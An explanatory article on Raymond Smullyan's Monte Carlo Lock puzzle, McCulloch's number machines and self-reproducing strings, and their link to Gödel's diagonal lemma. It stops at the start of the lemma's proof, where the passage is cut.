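# Smullyan's Mystery of the Monte Carlo Lock and fixed-point self-reference

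## The puzzle: a safe, five rules and three kinds of combination

The Mystery of the Monte Carlo Lock is a logic puzzle from the 1982 book *The Lady or the Tiger?* by the American logician Raymond Smullyan (1919–2017). A detective must open a bank safe without trying out combinations, using only a short list of rules about strings of letters. The rules describe a one-way relation between strings, and a string that bears this relation to itself opens the safe. Smullyan meant the puzzle to lead readers to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the 1931 result that no consistent, explicitly specified system of axioms can prove every truth of arithmetic.

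Smullyan's mathematical research centred on Gödel and Alfred Tarski, but the memorial essay *Raymond Smullyan, 1919–2017* (2017) names his puzzle books as his best-known contributions. Quite a few of those books end with Gödel's theorems. In Scientific American's *The Entertainer*, the mathematician Jim Henle calls the puzzles vastly entertaining as structures in their own right but "not especially helpful in understanding or explicating Gödel's work". The lock is a good test of that opinion because Smullyan designed it to convey Gödel's basic idea.

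It also takes up a large share of the book. The Mathematical Association of America's page on *The Lady or the Tiger?* lists four parts, and Part III has the same name as the puzzle. Its six chapters are "The Mystery of the Monte Carlo Lock", which states the problem, "A Curious Number Machine", "Craig's Law", "Fergusson's Laws", "Interlude: Let's Generalize!" and "The Key". Part IV, "Solvable or Unsolvable?", covers provability and truth. In the preface to *The Lady or the Tiger?* (1982), Smullyan reports that a student said the third and fourth parts read like a mathematical novel, and adds that the whole book could well have been named after the lock. *Math just for fun*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor, mentions that the book's second half was billed as the world's first "mathematical novel".

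### The safe

Inspector Craig of Scotland Yard is on his way home from Transylvania, the setting of an earlier chapter about vampires, when a telegram reaches him at Calais and calls him to Monte Carlo. A man named Martinez meets him at the station, takes him to a bank and explains that it has lost the combination to its largest safe. The only record was a card that an employee carelessly locked inside the safe, and nobody remembers what was on it.

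Guessing is too dangerous because a wrong combination may jam the lock for good. The bank would then have to blow the safe open, destroying an expensive mechanism and valuables inside. When Craig asks why a bank would use such a lock, Martinez says that he argued against it but the board of directors went ahead anyway. The safe also contains government papers that must come out on the morning of 2 June, so the bank will blow it open if nobody has found a combination by 1 June. The papers would survive the explosion because they are in a stronger inner safe, well away from the door.

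Craig does have a manuscript by a mathematician who once worked at the bank under the name Martin Farkus. Farkus studied the lock for hours at a time and considered it the most ingenious he had ever come across. He wrote down some of its properties as a puzzle for his colleagues, claiming that these were enough to work out a combination that opens the safe. His colleagues found the puzzle too hard and soon forgot about it. Farkus has since disappeared, and Martinez suspects that the name was false, so Craig cannot ask him for the answer.

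Farkus's combinations are all the finite strings of the 26 capital letters, with repetition allowed. BABXL, XEGGEXY and any single letter are examples. Guessing would be impractical even if the lock never jammed. The shortest solution Smullyan says he knows has ten letters, and there are about 141 trillion strings of that length.

Some combinations open the lock and some jam it. The rest have no effect on it at all, and Smullyan calls these neutral.

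### The five properties

Farkus's notes are based on the idea that one combination can be "specially related" to another. He never explains what this relation is, and only lists five properties that hold for any combinations x and y. The small letters stand for whole strings, so QxQ means a Q, then all the letters of x in order, then another Q. The notation x → y means that x is specially related to y.

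- Property Q: for every x, QxQ → x. So QCFRQ → CFR.
- Property L: if x → y, then Lx → Qy. Since QCFRQ → CFR, it follows that LQCFRQ → QCFR.
- Property V: if x → y, then Vx → the reverse of y, meaning y with its letters in the opposite order. So VQCFRQ → RFC.
- Property R: if x → y, then Rx → yy. So RQCFRQ → CFRCFR.
- Property Sp: if x → y, then x jamming the lock makes y neutral, and x being neutral makes y jam the lock. So if QCFRQ jams the lock, CFR is neutral, and if QCFRQ is neutral, CFR jams it.

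The first four properties are just about letters, so someone who had never seen a safe could apply them with pencil and paper. Only Property Sp connects the letters to the mechanism, and it mentions no particular letter.

Special relation is not symmetric. QCFRQ is specially related to CFR, but none of the rules makes CFR specially related to QCFRQ or to anything else. Every combination y has at least QyQ specially related to it, and usually many others. For example, both QABABQ and RQABQ are specially related to ABAB.

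We can apply properties L, V and R one after another, because each makes a new pair from an existing one. To work out VLQABQ, for example, we start with property Q, which gives QABQ → AB. Property L adds an L to the front of the left side and a Q to the front of the right side, so LQABQ → QAB. Property V then reverses the right side, so VLQABQ → BAQ. The letters before the first Q therefore take effect from right to left. Swapping V and L gives a different result, LVQABQ → QBA, because the reversal now happens before the extra Q is added, so that Q stays at the front.

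### How to read a combination

The letters L, V and R in front of the first Q are operators, and each one acts on the result of what follows it. The letters between the outer Qs are quoted. They stand for themselves, as a word does between quotation marks, so an L there is just a letter to copy.

A string can be read in at most one way, even if its quoted part contains Qs, because its first letter determines which property can apply. If the string begins with Q, only property Q can put it on the left of an arrow, since the other three produce left-hand sides that begin with L, V or R. Property Q applies to the whole string, so the string must also end in Q, and the quoted part is everything between the first Q and the last. The quoted part of QAQBQ is therefore AQB, not A. If the string begins with L, V or R, only the property of that name applies, and the same reasoning is repeated on the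 rest of the string, which is one letter shorter. The reader removes letters from the front in this way until reaching either a Q or a letter that has no rule.

| Combination | Operator letters | Quoted part | Specially related to |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAQBQ | none | AQB | AQB |
| LQAQBQ | L | AQB | QAQB |
| QLQAQQ | none | LQAQ | LQAQ |
| RVQCFRQ | R, V | CFR | RFCRFC |
| VLQABQ | V, L | AB | BAQ |
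| VLQAB | V, L | none, as the last Q is missing | nothing |
| BABXL | none | none | nothing |

In the third row, LQAQ contains the operator letter L, and on its own it is specially related to QA. Inside the quotation that L has no effect, so QLQAQQ is specially related to LQAQ exactly as written.

This way of reading also makes the relation easy to program. Ediger (2013), in *The Mystery of the Monte Carlo Lock*, provides a small emulator that accepts a string and computes what it is specially related to. He says that Smullyan's "if X produces Y" phrasing, which the book uses for its number machines, confused him until he saw that one works inwards through the remaining characters to the quotation, then applies the operators on the way back out. His emulator leaves out property Sp and does not show whether a combination opens the lock, jams it or is neutral, which the four letter rules alone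 do not determine.

So each combination is specially related to at most one other, as far as Farkus's properties go. Farkus does not claim that his list is complete, so the real lock might have related pairs that he never wrote down. Anything that follows from the five properties would still follow if it did.

### Why a self-related combination must open the lock

Property Sp looks unpromising as a way into a safe because it never mentions opening. It also doesn't fix the status of any ordinary combination. QAQ → A, so if QAQ jams the lock then A is neutral, and if QAQ is neutral then A jams the lock. But Craig doesn't know whether QAQ does either, and if QAQ opens the lock, property Sp implies nothing about A. All five properties would hold even for a lock that every combination opened, because no combination would then jam the lock or be neutral. So nobody can prove from the notes that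 a given combination fails. Craig needs a combination that must open the lock, whatever the others do.

Suppose there is a combination x with x → x. Property Sp holds for any two combinations x and y with x → y, and nothing prevents x and y from being the same string. Putting x in both places gives two statements:

- if x jams the lock, then x is neutral;
- if x is neutral, then x jams the lock.

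A neutral combination is one that has no effect on the lock, so no combination can be neutral and also jam it. If x jammed the lock, it would also be neutral, and if x were neutral, it would also jam the lock. Both cases are impossible. Every combination jams the lock, opens it or is neutral, so x must open it.

Both halves of property Sp are necessary. With the first half alone, a self-related combination x could not jam the lock but might still be neutral, so nothing would happen when Craig tried it. The third outcome, opening the lock, is necessary too. If every combination either jammed the lock or was neutral, a self-related combination would make Farkus's notes contradictory. Because a combination can also open the lock, the same reasoning shows that a self-related one does.

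The proof involves no testing, which matters because a wrong combination can jam the lock. Craig doesn't have to know how the mechanism works, what "specially related" really means, or what any other combination does. If Farkus's notes are accurate, he can be certain that x opens the lock before he touches the dial. The remaining problem is to find a string of letters that is specially related to itself, using only properties Q, L, V and R.

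### What is still missing

Nothing so far guarantees that such a string exists. Smullyan tells the reader that he knows one of ten letters and that there are others, but he gives no proof. Property Q is the only rule that produces a related pair without starting from another, so it is the natural one to try first. It fails on its own because it gives QyQ → y, and QyQ is always two letters longer than y. The two can therefore never be the same string, and no string can contain a complete quotation of itself.

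Property L adds one letter on each side of the arrow, so the gap in length stays at two. Property V adds a letter only on the left, which widens the gap. Only property R can close it, because it adds one letter on the left and doubles the right side.

Equal length isn't enough, however. The simplest attempt is RQyQ, which is specially related to yy. If y has n letters, RQyQ has n + 3 and yy has 2n, so the lengths agree when y has exactly three letters. Call these letters a, b and c. Then RQabcQ would have to be the same string as abcabc. The first letters give a = R, the last give c = Q, and the third give a = c. The attempt fails because R and Q are different letters.

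Smullyan doesn't expect his readers to find the answer at this point, and says there is a whole theory behind the lock which he will develop step by step. Craig also gets nowhere after struggling with the notes in Monte Carlo for several days, and goes home to London. After more fruitless work there, he puts the problem aside and visits Norman McCulloch, an old friend from Oxford who has built a machine that takes in one number and puts out another.

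## The number machines that teach the method

McCulloch's machine works on positive whole numbers but treats them as strings of digits and does no arithmetic. *McCullochovi stroji* (Hafner, 1987), an article in a Slovenian magazine for young mathematicians, retells how McCulloch explains the machine to Craig. No number may contain a 0. Writing two numbers side by side means joining them, not multiplying them, so if N is 53 and M is 728, NM is 53728.

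The first machine has only two rules:

- For any number X, 2X produces X.
- If X produces Y, then 3X produces Y2Y. Smullyan calls Y2Y the associate of Y.

By the first rule, 253 produces 53 and 27482 produces 7482. By the second rule, 327 produces 727 because 27 produces 7. The digit 2 therefore acts as an opening quotation mark. The quotation runs to the end of the number, so the machine, unlike the lock, needs no closing mark. The digit 3 is an operator, and the associate Y2Y is Y followed by a quotation of Y.

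### A number that produces itself

McCulloch's first problem for Craig is to find a number N that produces itself, which is a fixed point of the machine. Hafner finds one by working backwards from the rules. N can't begin with 2, because the machine would delete the 2 and return a shorter number. So N must be 3X, where X produces some Y, and the output Y2Y must equal 3X.

Since Y2Y begins with 3, so does Y. Y therefore has the form 3A, where A may be empty. Then 3X is 3A23A, so X is A23A. We need an A for which A23A produces 3A. The empty string works because 23 produces 3, which gives N = 323.

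The number 323 produces itself. The rule for 2 makes 23 produce 3, so the rule for 3 makes 323 produce the associate of 3, which is 323.

The last section showed that no combination can contain a complete quotation of itself, and the same is true of these numbers. But 323 quotes only its last digit. It consists of the operator 3 followed by 23, the quotation of 3, and the operator rebuilds the whole number from that quoted digit.

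Counting digits shows that no other number produces itself on this machine. Suppose a number has k 3s, then a 2, then a quoted part of n digits. It has k + n + 1 digits. Each 3 turns a string of n digits into one of 2n + 1, so the output has 2^k(n + 1) − 1 digits. If the number produces itself, these lengths must be equal, so (2^k − 1)(n + 1) = k + 1. Taking k = 1 gives n = 1, taking k = 2 would require an empty quoted part, and no other k works. The number must therefore be 32a for a single digit a. It produces a2a, so a is 3.

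### McCulloch's law

Hafner solves two more problems in the same backwards way: a number N that produces 7N, and one that produces its own associate, N2N. The answers are 3273 and 33233. Both follow at once from a general law:

For any string A, the number X = 32A3 produces AX.

The proof starts with 2A3, which produces A3. Putting a 3 in front gives 32A3, which therefore produces the associate of A3, A32A3. This is A followed by 32A3, so if X is 32A3, X produces AX. For example, when A is 7, X is 3273. Here 273 produces 73, so 3273 produces 73273, which is 7 followed by 3273. When A is empty, X is 323 again.

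microkanrenpy, a Python library for logic programming that recreates the book's machines, names this "McCulloch's law". The law does more than find fixed points. It lets someone choose any string A and get a number that produces its own digits with A in front. If A happens to consist of operators, feeding that output back into the machine makes them act on a number that contains them.

For example, if A = 3, then by the law 3233 produces 33233. Putting another 3 in front of 3233 makes 33233, which must produce the associate of 33233. So 33233 produces its own associate, as Hafner found.

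### Craig's law

McCulloch's second machine keeps both rules and adds two more, which Ediger places in the book's tenth chapter, "Craig's Law":

- If X produces Y, then 4X produces the reverse of Y.
- If X produces Y, then 5X produces YY, the repeat of Y.

The digits 4 and 5 work the same way as V and R on the lock. But the lock has no operator like 3, so 323 doesn't transfer to it directly.

According to *McCulloch's second machine*, a page on Esolang, a wiki about unusual programming languages, the machine accepts a number exactly when it consists of any (possibly empty) run of 3s, 4s and 5s, then a 2, then at least one more digit. As on the lock, the operator nearest the quotation acts first. If M is a string of operator digits and M(Y) is the result of applying them to Y in that order, then M2Y produces M(Y).

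Craig's law is that for any such M, the number X = M32M3 produces M(X). To prove it, let Z = 32M3, so that X = MZ. By McCulloch's law with A = M, Z produces MZ, which is X. Putting the operators M in front of Z applies them to what Z produces, so MZ, which is X, produces M(X).

Suppose we want a number that produces its own reverse. Reversal is the digit 4, so M = 4 and X = 43243. Working outwards from the quotation, 243 produces 43, then 3243 produces 43243, and 43243 produces 34234. The middle step rebuilds the entire number, including the first 4, which is applied last and reverses the result.

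The law is most useful for longer lists of operations. *Smullyan's numerical machines in Picat*, by Kjellerstrand, includes a question from a programmer who wanted a number that produces the repeat of the reverse of its own associate. The programmer complained that several attempts to avoid a brute-force search had all ended up as one. Craig's law gives the number without a search. The operations apply from right to left, with association first, then reversal, then repetition, so M = 543 and X = 543325433. The quotation 25433 and the 3 before it produce X itself. The remaining 3, 4 and 5 then form the associate of X, reverse it and repeat it.

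microkanrenpy's code also has a second law under Craig's name, involving an extra string A. An extra string is easy to include: X = M32AM3 produces M(AX), by the same proof. With M = 4 and A = 7, for example, 432743 produces 3472347, the reverse of 7432743. Craig's law itself closely resembles Kleene's recursion theorem, which shows that a program can be written as if it had its own text to work on.

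### Repetition instead of association

The second machine has another short fixed point, 5252, which doesn't use the digit 3. The number 252 produces 52, and a 5 in front repeats that output, so 5252 produces 5252.

This is the same idea as the failed attempt on the lock with RQyQ. The machine's version is 52Y, which produces YY. For 52Y to produce itself, it must equal YY. If Y has n digits, then n + 2 = 2n, so n = 2, and since YY must begin with 52, Y must be 52. This works because the machine has no closing mark like the Q that prevented a match on the lock.

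Repetition can replace association in the general laws too. The number 52A52 produces A52A52, which is A followed by the original number. It follows that M52M52 is a second solution to every problem that Craig's law solves:

| Operators M | M32M3 | M52M52 | What each number produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 323 | 5252 | itself |
| 4 | 43243 | 452452 | its own reverse |
| 5 | 53253 | 552552 | its own repeat |
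| 3 | 33233 | 352352 | its own associate |

Kjellerstrand searched all strings of the digits 2 to 5 up to ten digits long and found eight that produce themselves. These are 323, 5252, three with seven digits (3442344, 4342434 and 4432443) and three with eight (44524452, 45424542 and 54425442). The six longer ones are the first two with a pair of reversals added. Reversing Y and then forming its associate gives the same result as forming the associate first and then reversing it. Reversal and repetition can also be done in either order. Two 4s therefore cancel wherever they appear among the operators.

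### Two numbers that produce each other

The chapter after "Craig's Law" is "Fergusson's Laws", named after another of the book's characters. microkanrenpy has no function named after Fergusson, and MAA lists the chapter title but doesn't state the laws. They probably concern pairs of numbers, since pairs are the natural next step.

For any strings A and B, let X = 32A2B3 and Y = 2BX. Then X produces AY and Y produces BX. Y produces BX by the rule for 2. By McCulloch's law, with A2B in place of A, X produces A2BX, which is AY because Y = 2BX.

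If A and B are both empty, X is 3223 and Y is 23223, and each produces the other. The quotation 223 produces 23, so 3223 produces 23223, and deleting the first digit of 23223 gives 3223. If A = 7 and B = 8, X is 327283 and Y is 28327283. Then X produces 728327283, which is 7Y, and Y produces 8327283, which is 8X.

The same pattern works with operators. If M and N are any two strings of operator digits, X = M32N2M3 and Y = N2X, then X produces M(Y) and Y produces N(X). Y produces N(X) because it consists of the operators N followed by a quotation of X. X produces M(Y) because, by McCulloch's law, the part of X after the first M produces N2X, which is Y. For example, M = 4 and N = 5 give X = 4325243 and Y = 524325243. X then produces 342523425, the reverse of Y, and Y produces 43252434325243, the repeat of X.

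### Feeding the output back in

Two numbers that produce each other form a loop when each output is put back into the machine. Esolang calls a number mortal if this process eventually reaches a number the machine rejects, and immortal if it goes on for ever. According to MAA, the last part of the book has a chapter called "Mortal and Immortal Numbers".

The second machine shows several kinds of behaviour:

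| Start | Successive outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3273 | 73273 | stops, as no rule applies to a leading 7 |
| 323 | 323, 323, … | never changes |
| 3243 | 43243, 34234, 43243, … | alternates between two numbers |
| 3235 | 35235, 353523535, … | grows very fast |
| 5232 | 3232, 32232, 2322232, 322232, … | grows slowly |

The third output from 3235 has 69 digits, the fourth has 15,445, and the fifth would have just over a billion. The outputs grow this quickly because operators get copied to the front of the number, where they act in the next run. The 15,445-digit number begins with 3 and 5 alternating eight times, followed by a 2 and a quotation of 15,428 digits. Applying a 5 and then a 3 turns n digits into 4n + 1, and the machine does this eight times in a single run.

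The sequence starting from 5232 grows far more slowly, and it never stops or repeats. After one step it reaches 3232, which has the form 3, then n 2s, then 32, with n = 1. The machine forms an associate from such a number, then spends n − 1 steps deleting 2s from the front, which leaves a number of the same form with one more 2. Each round therefore takes one step longer than the last, and 3232 takes 4,656 steps to reach the 100-digit number of this form.

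The Esolang user b_jonas asks for a proof of whether an algorithm can decide if a given number is mortal. If a number stops or enters a loop, running the machine will eventually reveal it. But if the numbers keep growing, even a long run might still stop later. Simple rules don't guarantee that such an algorithm exists. The logician Emil Post's tag systems only delete symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end, yet some of them can imitate any computer program, and no algorithm can tell in every case whether those systems will stop.

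The answer is easy to prove for many numbers. Esolang notes that any number with a digit other than 2, 3, 4 or 5 is mortal. Association and repetition don't change the digits before the first such digit or after the last one, and reversal only swaps these two groups. Each run also removes at least one digit from the front, so the combined length of the two groups falls every time, which can't continue forever.

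In the other direction, a number is immortal if it contains only the digits 2 to 5 and has a 2 somewhere between two 3s. The machine accepts such a number because at least one digit follows its first 2. If one of the operators is a 3, the quoted part also contains a 3, and forming the associate puts a 2 between two copies of that part. If none of the operators is a 3, both 3s and the 2 between them are in the quoted part, and they remain in the output. Either way, the output again has a 2 between two 3s, so the machine accepts it too, and the process never ends.

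That leaves numbers whose 3s have no 2 between them. If those 3s are among the operators, the output has no 3s. If they are in the quoted part and there is a 5 among the operators, the machine makes at least two copies of that part. If the quoted part contains a 2, the output then has a 2 between two 3s and is immortal. Otherwise, the machine rejects the output. Without a 5, the operators can only be 4s, which leave a shorter number, and a number can't keep getting shorter for ever. So a few runs either settle the question or lead to a number made up only of 2s, 4s and 5s.

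These last numbers are harder to classify. 5252 keeps producing itself, but 525 produces 55 and stops, so a 2 between two 5s is not enough to make a number immortal. Adding a reversal changes the outcome again, since 45252 produces 2525, which leads to 525 and then to 55. Esolang has no proof that an algorithm can or cannot classify all such numbers.

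## Building a combination that is related to itself

On McCulloch's machines, the digit 3 copies a string and puts a quotation mark between the copies. The lock's R only copies, so any new quotation mark (Q) has to come from L, the only letter that adds one.

Suppose some string M of operator letters turned every y into yQyQ. Then MQyQ would be specially related to yQyQ for every y. Choosing y to be M would make MQMQ specially related to itself, which is what Craig needs.

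M must turn y into yQyQ. This string is yQ repeated, so R can produce it from yQ. L adds a Q at the front rather than the end, so we reverse y with V, add the Q with L, and reverse the result with V. VLV therefore turns y into yQ, and RVLV turns y into yQyQ.

Taking M = RVLV gives the combination RVLVQRVLVQ. Here is the check, starting from the quotation and working outwards:

| Combination | Specially related to | Step |
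|---|---|---|
| QRVLVQ | RVLV | remove the outer Qs |
| VQRVLVQ | VLVR | reverse |
| LVQRVLVQ | QVLVR | add a Q at the front |
| VLVQRVLVQ | RVLVQ | reverse |
| RVLVQRVLVQ | RVLVQRVLVQ | repeat |

The last row has the same ten letters on both sides. By property Sp, any combination related to itself opens the lock, so Craig can dial this one safely.

### The same answer in digits

In "The Key", the chapter that solves the mystery, McCulloch has a new machine. Ediger lists its four rules:

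- For any number X, 2X2 produces X.
- If X produces Y, then 6X produces 2Y.
- If X produces Y, then 4X produces the reverse of Y.
- If X produces Y, then 5X produces YY.

Esolang's *McCulloch's third machine* works like the lock but has no safe to open. Its digits 2, 4, 5 and 6 correspond to the letters Q, V, R and L, so RVLVQRVLVQ becomes 5464254642, a number that produces itself. The short answers from the earlier machines no longer work. The number 323 fails because there is no rule for 3, and 5252 fails because of the new closing mark. The machine now treats 252 as a quotation of 5 alone, so 5252 produces 55.

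### A law for the lock

The construction also works for relations other than identity. Let N be any string of operator letters, and let N(X) be the result of applying them to X. Then the combination

X = NRVLVQNRVLVQ

is specially related to N(X). The quoted part is NRVLV. The operators VLV add a Q at its end, and R repeats the result, which gives NRVLVQNRVLVQ. That is X, and the operators in N then act on it. This is the lock's version of Craig's law.

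| N | X | Specially related to |
|---|---|---|
| none | RVLVQRVLVQ | X |
| V | VRVLVQVRVLVQ | the reverse of X |
| L | LRVLVQLRVLVQ | QX |
| R | RRVLVQRRVLVQ | XX |
| VV | VVRVLVQVVRVLVQ | X |

The last row gives a new solution, since reversing X twice leaves it unchanged. Adding more pairs of Vs gives infinitely many.

### All the self-related combinations

Esolang lists two other numbers that produce themselves on this machine, 4564245642 (VRLVQVRLVQ in letters) and 46452464522 (VLVRQVLVRQQ). Ediger says the solutions are "apparently" enumerable. If one combination is specially related to another only when the four letter rules make it so, counting letters gives the full list of self-related combinations.

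Suppose x is specially related to itself. Then x has the form MQyQ, where M is its string of operators and y is its quoted part. If M has r Rs, then M(y) contains 2^r copies of y, some perhaps reversed, plus any Qs that the Ls added. Suppose y has s Rs. Then M(y) has 2^r × s of them and x has r + s, so

r = (2^r − 1)s.

We already know that r can't be 0, because without an R the output is always too short. If r is 2 or more, 2^r − 1 is larger than r, so no whole number s works. Therefore r = s = 1, so M and y each have exactly one R.

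With a single R, the output has two copies of y. By the same count, M and y have equal numbers of Vs and of Ls, and the 22 letters without a rule can't appear.

Counting the Qs narrows the possibilities further. An L to the right of R acts before the repetition, so its Q appears twice in the output. An L to the left of R acts afterwards and adds only one Q. If R has *a* Ls to its right and *b* Ls to its left, and *y* contains *q* Qs, then the output has 2*q* + 2*a* + *b* Qs and *x* has *q* + 2. These counts must be equal, so *q* + 2*a* + *b* = 2, which leaves four possibilities.

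- **a = 1, b = 0, q = 0.** The output is two copies of y or its reverse, each with a Q at the same end. As x starts with an operator, those Qs must be on the right. Comparing this with MQyQ gives y = M, so x = MQMQ.
- **a = 0, b = 1, q = 1.** The single L acts after the repetition, and its Q must end up last. The rest of x, MQy, is then some string w written twice, so y is one letter longer than M. The first half is MQ, and the second half, y, must be the same. So x = MQMQQ.
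- **a = 0, b = 2, q = 0.** Both Qs are added after the repetition, so they can only be at the ends of the output. But x has a Q in the middle, between M and y, so this case is impossible.
- **a = 0, b = 0, q = 2.** Here x is some w written twice, where w is y or its reverse, and y is two letters longer than M. So w is MQ followed by the first letter of y. That letter must be a Q because x ends in Q, which makes w = MQQ. Since y starts with Q and w doesn't, y must be the reverse of w and start with QQ. Then x starts with MQQQ, but w written twice starts with MQQ and the first letter of M, which isn't a Q. This case is impossible too.

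In the two cases that work, the Vs have to move the added Q to the right-hand end without leaving the copies of y backwards, which happens exactly when there is an odd number of Vs on each side of L. So every self-related combination is built from a string M that consists of one L, one R and some Vs, with an odd number of Vs on each side of L. If R is to the left of L, the combination is MQMQ. If R is to the right of L, it is MQMQQ.

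The shortest ones come from VLV, with an R inserted in any of the four possible places:

| M | Self-related combination | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| RVLV | RVLVQRVLVQ | 10 |
| VRLV | VRLVQVRLVQ | 10 |
| VLRV | VLRVQVLRVQQ | 11 |
| VLVR | VLVRQVLVRQQ | 11 |

So no self-related combination has fewer than ten letters, and only two have exactly ten. The ten-letter string that Smullyan said he knew must be one of those two. The next shortest are six combinations of 14 letters and six of 15.

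### Which combinations must open the lock

A combination x is a safe choice even if it isn't related to itself, as long as x → y for some y that opens the lock. If x jammed the lock, property Sp would make y neutral, and if x were neutral, y would jam the lock. Since y opens the lock, x must open it too.

Eight letters, rather than ten, are enough to open the lock. According to Esolang, the number 52546422 produces 5464254642. On the lock, 52546422 is RQRVLVQQ, whose quoted part is RVLVQ. R repeats that part to give RVLVQRVLVQ, which opens the lock, so RQRVLVQQ must open it as well.

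Seven letters are never enough to guarantee this. To see why, we need to know which combinations must open, and that depends on where the arrows lead.

Under the four letter rules, each combination is specially related to at most one combination, so following the relation from any starting point gives a single path. The path may stop, continue through new combinations forever, or enter a loop, and a combination related to itself is a loop of length one.

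Every combination in a loop with an odd number of combinations opens the lock. If one didn't, it would either jam the lock or be neutral, and by property Sp the next one would do the opposite. Jamming and neutral would then alternate around the loop, so after an odd number of steps the starting combination would have the opposite label, which is a contradiction. It follows that every combination whose path leads into such a loop also opens the lock.

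The law for the lock can produce a loop of three. Take N = VLVLVLVL. Each VL adds a Q at the front and then reverses the string, so four of them put two Qs at each end and leave X itself the right way round. The resulting X has 26 letters:

VLVLVLVLRVLVQVLVLVLVLRVLVQ

It starts the loop X → QQXQQ → QXQ → X. None of these three combinations is related to itself, but all of them must open the lock.

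With N = VLVL, the loop has only two combinations, X → QXQ → X. Farkus's notes would then hold if X jammed the lock and QXQ were neutral. Whenever a path doesn't lead into an odd loop, we can likewise label the combinations on it, and on any paths that join it, alternately as jamming and neutral, and property Sp holds throughout. So the combinations that the notes guarantee will open the lock are exactly those whose paths lead into an odd loop.

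Craig's solution is RVLVQ written twice. Three copies of RVLVQ are specially related to four, four to six, six to ten, and ten to eighteen. In general, k copies are specially related to 2(k − 1) copies, so the two-copy combination is specially related to itself, while starting with more copies produces an endless series of longer combinations. Craig shouldn't dial the 15-letter version, since it could jam the lock without contradicting the notes.

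We can now rule out combinations of seven letters or fewer. Any loop must use R, because without it the strings keep getting shorter. It must also use V, because otherwise the run of Qs at the right-hand end loses a letter at every step. No rule creates a new R or V except by copying, so a combination whose path reaches a loop must have both letters in its quoted part. The shortest combination that must open also needs an R among its operators, since otherwise the next combination on its path would be shorter and would have to open too. This leaves few candidates to check by hand, and within three steps each reaches a combination related to nothing.

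Ediger jokes that the lock must be "an intricate piece of machinery indeed" if it really obeys property Sp. A lock that opens only when the notes force it to would be the hard version to build, because its mechanism would have to recognise every path that leads into an odd loop. Paths that keep growing pose the same difficulty as growing numbers do on McCulloch's second machine.

### A later puzzle about strings that name themselves

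Smullyan returned to the idea in a later book, *Satan, Cantor and Infinity*. Lippert's *A brief digression* adapts one of its puzzles for a programming blog. The alphabet is S, E, R, M, K and V, and some strings "name" others. S and E are the opening and closing quotation marks, so SRME names RM. The other four letters are operators, and each changes whatever the rest of the string names. R repeats it, V reverses it, M puts an S before it and an E after it, and K deletes its first letter if it has at least two.

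The challenge is to find a string that names itself. M adds both quotation marks at once, so we may have to use K to delete an unwanted one.

Smullyan's answer has 18 letters, KMKRVKVMSKMKRVKVME. Its eight operators, KMKRVKVM, turn any y into ySyE, which is y followed by a quotation of y. M makes SyE, and VKV removes the E from the end. R then gives SySy, K removes the first S, M adds an S at the front and an E at the end, and K removes the new S. Writing the eight operators followed by their own quotation gives a string that names itself, just as with RVLV on the lock.

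Smullyan invited readers to find something shorter. Lippert found RKMKSERKMKSE, which has 12 letters and no V, and conjectured that it was the shortest. Comments on the original post, Microsoft's *A brief digression*, soon disproved this with the nine-letter string KMRSKMRSE. One reader had searched for solutions in order of length and reported that all the others had at least 12 letters.

The nine-letter string saves space by putting its opening mark inside the quotation. The quoted part is KMRS, which R repeats to give KMRSKMRS. M then adds an S at the front and an E at the end, and K deletes that S. The lock's 11-letter solutions have the same design, except that the quoted part ends in a Q and L adds the final Q after the repetition. This design gives a lock combination one letter longer than the shortest solution, but in the naming puzzle it gives a string half as long as Smullyan's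 answer.

Another commenter noticed that the rules give cases where one string names another but don't exclude other cases, so they would still hold if every string named every other string. The commenter proposed a sixth rule that makes naming the smallest relation satisfying the other five. KMRSKMRSE names itself with or without this rule, but the claim that no shorter string names itself depends on it. The list of self-related combinations for the lock depends on the same assumption, but Craig's ten-letter combination does not.

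*The Riddle of Scheherazade* has a similar puzzle with digits. Jones (2006), in *Using Mathematica to solve Smullyan "Scheherazade" puzzle?*, asks whether there is a clever way to avoid testing every string. In that version, 1x2 gives x, 3 repeats a string, 4 reverses it, and 7 adds a 2 at the front. Putting the opening mark, 1, inside the quotation works here too. In 47431474312, the quoted part is 47431. The 3 repeats it, and 474 then adds the missing 2 at the end, which gives the original number.

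## What the lock shares with the diagonal lemma and the recursion theorem

Smullyan had worked out the idea behind Craig's combination 25 years earlier in his paper *Languages in which self reference is possible* (1957), reprinted in Bartlett's *Reflexivity* (1992). The paper is about sentences that are true exactly when they have some chosen property. Its main tool is the norm of an expression, which is the expression followed by its own quotation.

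### The norm

Smullyan starts with a toy language that has only three signs, φ, N and a star. Stars are the quotation marks. The language has three rules:

- `*E*` names the expression E.
- If X names E, then `NX` names the norm of E, which is `E*E*`.
- If X names E, then `φX` is a sentence, and it is true exactly when E has the chosen property P.

By the first rule, `*N*` names N. So `N*N*` names the norm of N, which is `N*N*` itself. In the same way, `N*φN*` names the norm of φN, which is `φN*φN*`. Putting φ in front of `N*φN*` gives the sentence `φN*φN*`, which is true exactly when `φN*φN*` has property P.

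The lock has no single letter for the norm, but RVLV turns y into yQyQ, which is the norm of y with Q as the quotation mark. If we replace N by RVLV and each star by Q, `N*N*` becomes RVLVQRVLVQ, Craig's combination. If we also replace φ by any string M of operator letters, `φN*φN*` becomes MRVLVQMRVLVQ. This is the law for the lock from the last section, with M in place of N because N now stands for the norm.

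McCulloch's digit 3 forms a norm too, but with no closing quotation mark, so 323 is `N*N*` without the last star.

Smullyan later used the norm in a real system of arithmetic, where each expression has a code number and the numeral for that number serves as the expression's quotation. The system has nine signs. To find the code of an expression, we replace its signs by the digits 1 to 9, read the result as an ordinary number and add 1. The numeral for n is the ninth sign written n times.

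For example, the expression made up of the third sign and then the sixth has the digits 36, and adding 1 gives its code, 37. Its norm is the expression followed by the numeral for 37, so the digits of the norm are 36 followed by 37 nines. Adding 1 gives the norm's code, which is 37 followed by 37 zeros, or 37 × 10³⁷. In general, if an expression has code x, its norm has code x · 10ˣ, so one multiplication and one power are enough to express the norm in arithmetic.

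### The diagonal lemma

Gödel's own construction from 1931 uses substitution where Smullyan uses the norm. Logicians now state the general result behind it as the diagonal lemma:

For every formula F(x) of a strong enough theory, there is a sentence G such that the theory proves G ↔ F(⌜G⌝).

Here ⌜G⌝ is the numeral for G's code, and ↔ means that both sides have the same truth value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* assumes only that the theory contains Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory that covers a few basic facts about addition and multiplication.

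The proof has four steps.

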